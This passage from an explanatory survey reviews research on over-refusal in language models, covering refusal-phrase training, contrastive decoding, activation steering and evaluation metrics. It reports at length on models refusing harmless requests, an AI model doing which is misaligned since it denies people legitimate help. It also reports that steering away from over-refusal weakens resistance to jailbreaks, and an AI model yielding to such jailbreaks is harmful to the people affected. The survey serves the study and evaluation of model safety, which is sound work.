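Preference pairs can also move the boundary between answering and refusing. Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, trained LLaVA-1.5, which answers questions about images, to say "I don't know" when it lacks a fact. They asked the model each question ten times and counted a fact as known if at least 70% of the replies were correct. About 60% of the questions were about known facts. The training pairs ranked the correct answer above a stock refusal for known facts, and the stock refusal above the model's most confident wrong answer for unknown facts.

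They compared fine-tuning on the preferred replies with three pairwise methods. DPO used the fine-tuned model as its reference model. CPO works without a reference model. ORPO adds cross-entropy on the preferred reply to a pairwise loss that compares odds, p / (1 − p), instead of probabilities. The odds of an improbable reply are almost the same as its probability, so ORPO is close to the pairwise loss with an anchor. These are the results for the 7B model with no examples in the prompt:

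| Training | Correct answers, % of all questions | Unknown facts met with a refusal, % |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.8 | 5 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred replies | 34.4 | 82 |
| DPO | 51.9 | 14 |
| CPO | 44.4 | 35 |
| ORPO | 45.9 | 35 |

Fine-tuning taught the model to refuse but reduced its correct answers by a quarter, presumably because it began to refuse questions it could answer. The model trained with DPO had the highest rate of correct answers but seldom refused when asked about unknown facts. The stock refusal was the rejected reply in about 60% of the pairs and the preferred reply in the rest. According to Razin and colleagues, this kind of conflict worsens likelihood displacement. ORPO kept the original rate of correct answers and more of the wanted refusals, as one would expect from a loss with an anchor, although CPO did almost as well.

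These refusals concern missing knowledge, where a wrong refusal and a wrong answer may be equally bad. Song and colleagues add correct answers and justified refusals together into a single score, and fine-tuning scored best in this setting (67.1%, against 60.0% for ORPO). A developer whose model must refuse dangerous requests would have to look at the two parts separately. DPO's result is a warning for that case, because training against a stock refusal on some prompts left the model refusing few of the prompts that called for a refusal.

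### Fifteen refusal phrases, or none

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) studied the wording of the refusals that a model learns from. A typical refusal in safety data opens with a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and then gives a reason. They kept the harmful prompts the same, varied only the replies, and fine-tuned base models on 256 such examples along with 1,024 ordinary ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the percentages were:

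| Replies to harmful prompts in training | XSTest harmless prompts answered | OKTest harmless prompts answered | AdvBench harmful requests complied with | MaliciousInstruct harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement, then reason | 39 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44 | 46 | 2 | 4 |
| One of 15 statements, then reason | 55 | 55 | 2 | 2 |
| Reason only | 71 | 60 | 2 | 6 |
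| Reason only, naming the requested action | 80 | 72 | 4 | 5 |

Varying the refusal statement helped a good deal, but leaving it out helped more. The polite opening did nearly as much harm as the refusal statement, although it does not refuse anything, so much of the damage seems to come from starting every reply to a harmful prompt the same way. When Kim and Kim moved the statement to the end of the reply, the model also answered more of the XSTest prompts, 60% instead of 39%.

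In a further experiment by Kim and Kim, the model linked a fixed statement to a word instead of to a harmful intention. They added the statement only to replies whose prompts contained one particular word, such as "shoot", and used reasons alone for the rest. The trained model then answered 72% of harmless questions containing "shoot", such as questions about photography, compared with 88% when no reply had the statement. Its answers to harmless questions about drugs, killing and stealing hardly changed.

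This is a good reason not to use one fixed sentence as the refusal in losses that *raise* the probability of refusing, such as the one in the defence step of adversarial training. CAT uses one, which may have contributed to its models' over-refusal. Refusals that give reasons specific to the request would probably better teach a model which requests to refuse, though nobody seems to have tried them in adversarial training.

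The implication for losses that *lower* the probability of a refusal sentence is less direct. If a model refuses the Python question because it has linked "kill" to a stock opening, suppressing the opening may leave the link intact, and the model can still respond to "kill" with a reworded refusal. A model that has learned to decline by giving reasons has no stock sentence for the loss to suppress.

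### Adjusting refusal tokens without training

Adaptive contrastive decoding (AdaCD), the method proposed in *Please refuse to answer me!*, changes how the model picks the first few tokens of a reply, without changing its weights. The model computes the logits for each of these tokens with and without an added instruction to refuse. The difference shows which tokens the instruction favours, and softmax turns it into a distribution over refusal tokens. AdaCD then subtracts a multiple of this distribution to make a refusal less likely, or adds it to make one more likely.

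The choice depends on how much the instruction changes the model's behaviour. If the most likely token is the same with and without the instruction, and the model is about equally confident in both cases, AdaCD treats the request as malicious and strengthens the refusal. Otherwise, it weakens the refusal. This rule can't distinguish a mistaken refusal that the model gives with great confidence from a correct one, so AdaCD would strengthen the mistaken refusal too.

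The paper's example is a question about killing someone in the video game *Call of Duty*. Qwen3-8B gave a probability of 60.8% to "I", the first word of its refusal, 0.87% to "Kill" and 0.41% to "Sure". After the subtraction, "Kill" had 90% and "Sure" had 10%. As with plain unlikelihood, the most likely non-refusing token received most of the freed probability, and its ratio to "Sure" rose from about 2:1 to 9:1.

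The next table gives average refusal rates over three models, in percent.

| Decoding | Harmless-looking requests refused | Malicious requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 29.5 | 99.5 |
| Always add the refusal distribution | 48.0 | 99.9 |
| Always subtract it | 14.8 | 97.5 |
| AdaCD | 19.2 | 99.6 |

The switch gives up about four points of the possible reduction in over-refusal and recovers two points of safety. (The paper puts the improvement in refusals of malicious requests over normal decoding at 0.13 points, but its own results give about 0.08.)

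Evidence also suggests that constant suppression harms the text. GPT-4 rated replies to general requests on five qualities, and the average was 4.43 under normal decoding, 4.49 with AdaCD, and 3.88 with SelfCD, an earlier method that always subtracts a refusal distribution. With SelfCD, the score for depth fell from 3.88 to 2.74. SelfCD also obtains its refusal distribution from a different instruction, so the constant subtraction may not be the only cause.

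### The cost to safety

Nearly all the harmful prompts in these tests are openly harmful, so a model can pass and still have become easier to trick with a *jailbreak*, a prompt written to get around its safety training. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, measured this for *steering*, which makes a behaviour more or less likely by changing the model's activations while it writes. They used five steering methods to reduce over-refusal in four chat models.

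One of the methods, partial orthogonalisation, is meant to protect justified refusals. It finds a direction in the activations associated with mistaken refusals, removes the part it shares with justified refusals, and suppresses the rest. The table shows the method's results before and after steering, in percent.

| Model | Harmless OR-Bench prompts answered | Safe replies to direct harmful requests | Safe replies to the same kind of request with a jailbreak |
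|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43 → 100 | 97 → 94 | 55 → 30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52 → 87 | 88 → 93 | 60 → 48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 → 92 | 95 → 96 | 92 → 83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 35 → 55 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 50 |

This method preserved general ability, changing MMLU scores by no more than two points. Safety on direct requests also remained stable, but resistance to jailbreaks fell in every model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the five methods lowered this resistance by 19 to 30 percentage points, or 35% to 55% of its original level.

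Goyal and Daumé suggest that this happens because a harmful request with a jailbreak attached lies close to harmless requests in the model's activations. A change that makes the model more willing to answer requests in that region therefore affects both.

Reducing over-refusal does not always weaken resistance to jailbreaks. Kim and Kim tested their models on four benchmarks of jailbreak-style prompts. After training on reasons alone, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 20% of the prompts and Mistral-7B with 15%. After training on statements with reasons, they complied with 21% and 16%. But Kim and Kim improved the safety data before the model had learned to refuse, while steering weakens refusals in a model that already refuses. Training an existing chat model against a refusal sentence is more like steering in this respect. Goyal and Daumé did not test such losses, but a trainer who uses one should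 check resistance to jailbreaks as well as refusals of direct requests.

### Measuring refusals and nonsense separately

A string of random words contains no refusal phrase, so a test that only looks for such phrases counts it as a successful answer. A test for harmful replies counts it as safe, as in the SafeMLLM experiments. Take two invented models, each given 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts:

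| | Harmless: refused | Harmless: answered | Harmless: nonsense | Harmful: refused | Harmful: complied | Harmful: nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 92 | 3 | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 60 |

On the harmless prompts, model B scores 100% under phrase matching and model A scores 95%. A harmfulness judge flags none of model B's replies as harmful and five of model A's. Model B scores better on both tests, although half its replies to harmless prompts are useless.

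Something like this may have happened in one of Goyal and Daumé's experiments. They optimised a steering vector to make compliant replies more likely, and it badly damaged Qwen2.5-7B. The model's MMLU score fell from 62% to 33%, and its replies became much less fluent. Yet its rate of safe replies to direct harmful requests rose from 88% to 93%, and it lost less resistance to jailbreaks than under any other method. They detected the damage to fluency with a separate score. But they computed that score on replies to ordinary requests and judged compliance by the absence of refusal phrases, so a model that broke down only on harmless-looking prompts could pass both checks.

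*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes refusal from incoherence in text sampled at high *temperature*, where both occur. Temperature is a constant that divides all logits, and raising it makes the output more varied. In the earlier four-token example, a temperature of 2 lowers the probability of "Sorry" from 90% to 65% but raises that of the stray token from 1% to 7%. A response without a refusal could therefore be either compliant or incoherent.

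For each of seven models, they first collected the prompts that the model refused when it always chose the most likely token. They then sampled ten replies to each prompt at high temperature and made these checks:

- Three judge models label each reply, and it counts as a refusal if at least two agree.
- A separate score, computed with a small language model, detects degenerate text. A degenerate reply does not count as a preserved refusal.
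- They also report how many of the refused prompts got at least one coherent reply that was not a refusal, so nonsense does not count as compliance.

At a temperature of 2, the models preserved 91.9% of their refusals on average. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts got a coherent non-refusal in at least one of the ten samples. Howard and colleagues propose having the model first begin a reply using its most likely tokens. If that reply is a refusal, the system returns it. Otherwise, it discards the text and samples normally. This raised the share of preserved refusals to 98.3%.

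Their main measure counts every refusal as worth keeping, including mistaken ones. A researcher evaluating a repair for over-refusal would apply the same checks separately to harmless and harmful prompts, which gives the six columns in the table above.

Phrase matching also misses some refusals. Howard and colleagues' method recognises refusals by their openings, and it missed between 2.5% and 20.3% of them even though the list of openings was extended for each model. Most of the missed refusals began with a deflection, an objection or a refusal phrase that was not on the list. The reasons-only replies in Kim and Kim's training data would be even harder to catch, because they contain no refusal phrase by design.

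Language models used as judges are not fully reliable either. The two that Lu and colleagues used differed by up to 16 percentage points on the share of harmless prompts answered. Partial answers may explain some such disagreements. Kim and Kim told their judge not to count partial refusals or overly cautious replies as genuine compliance, and its labels agreed closely with human ones, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.
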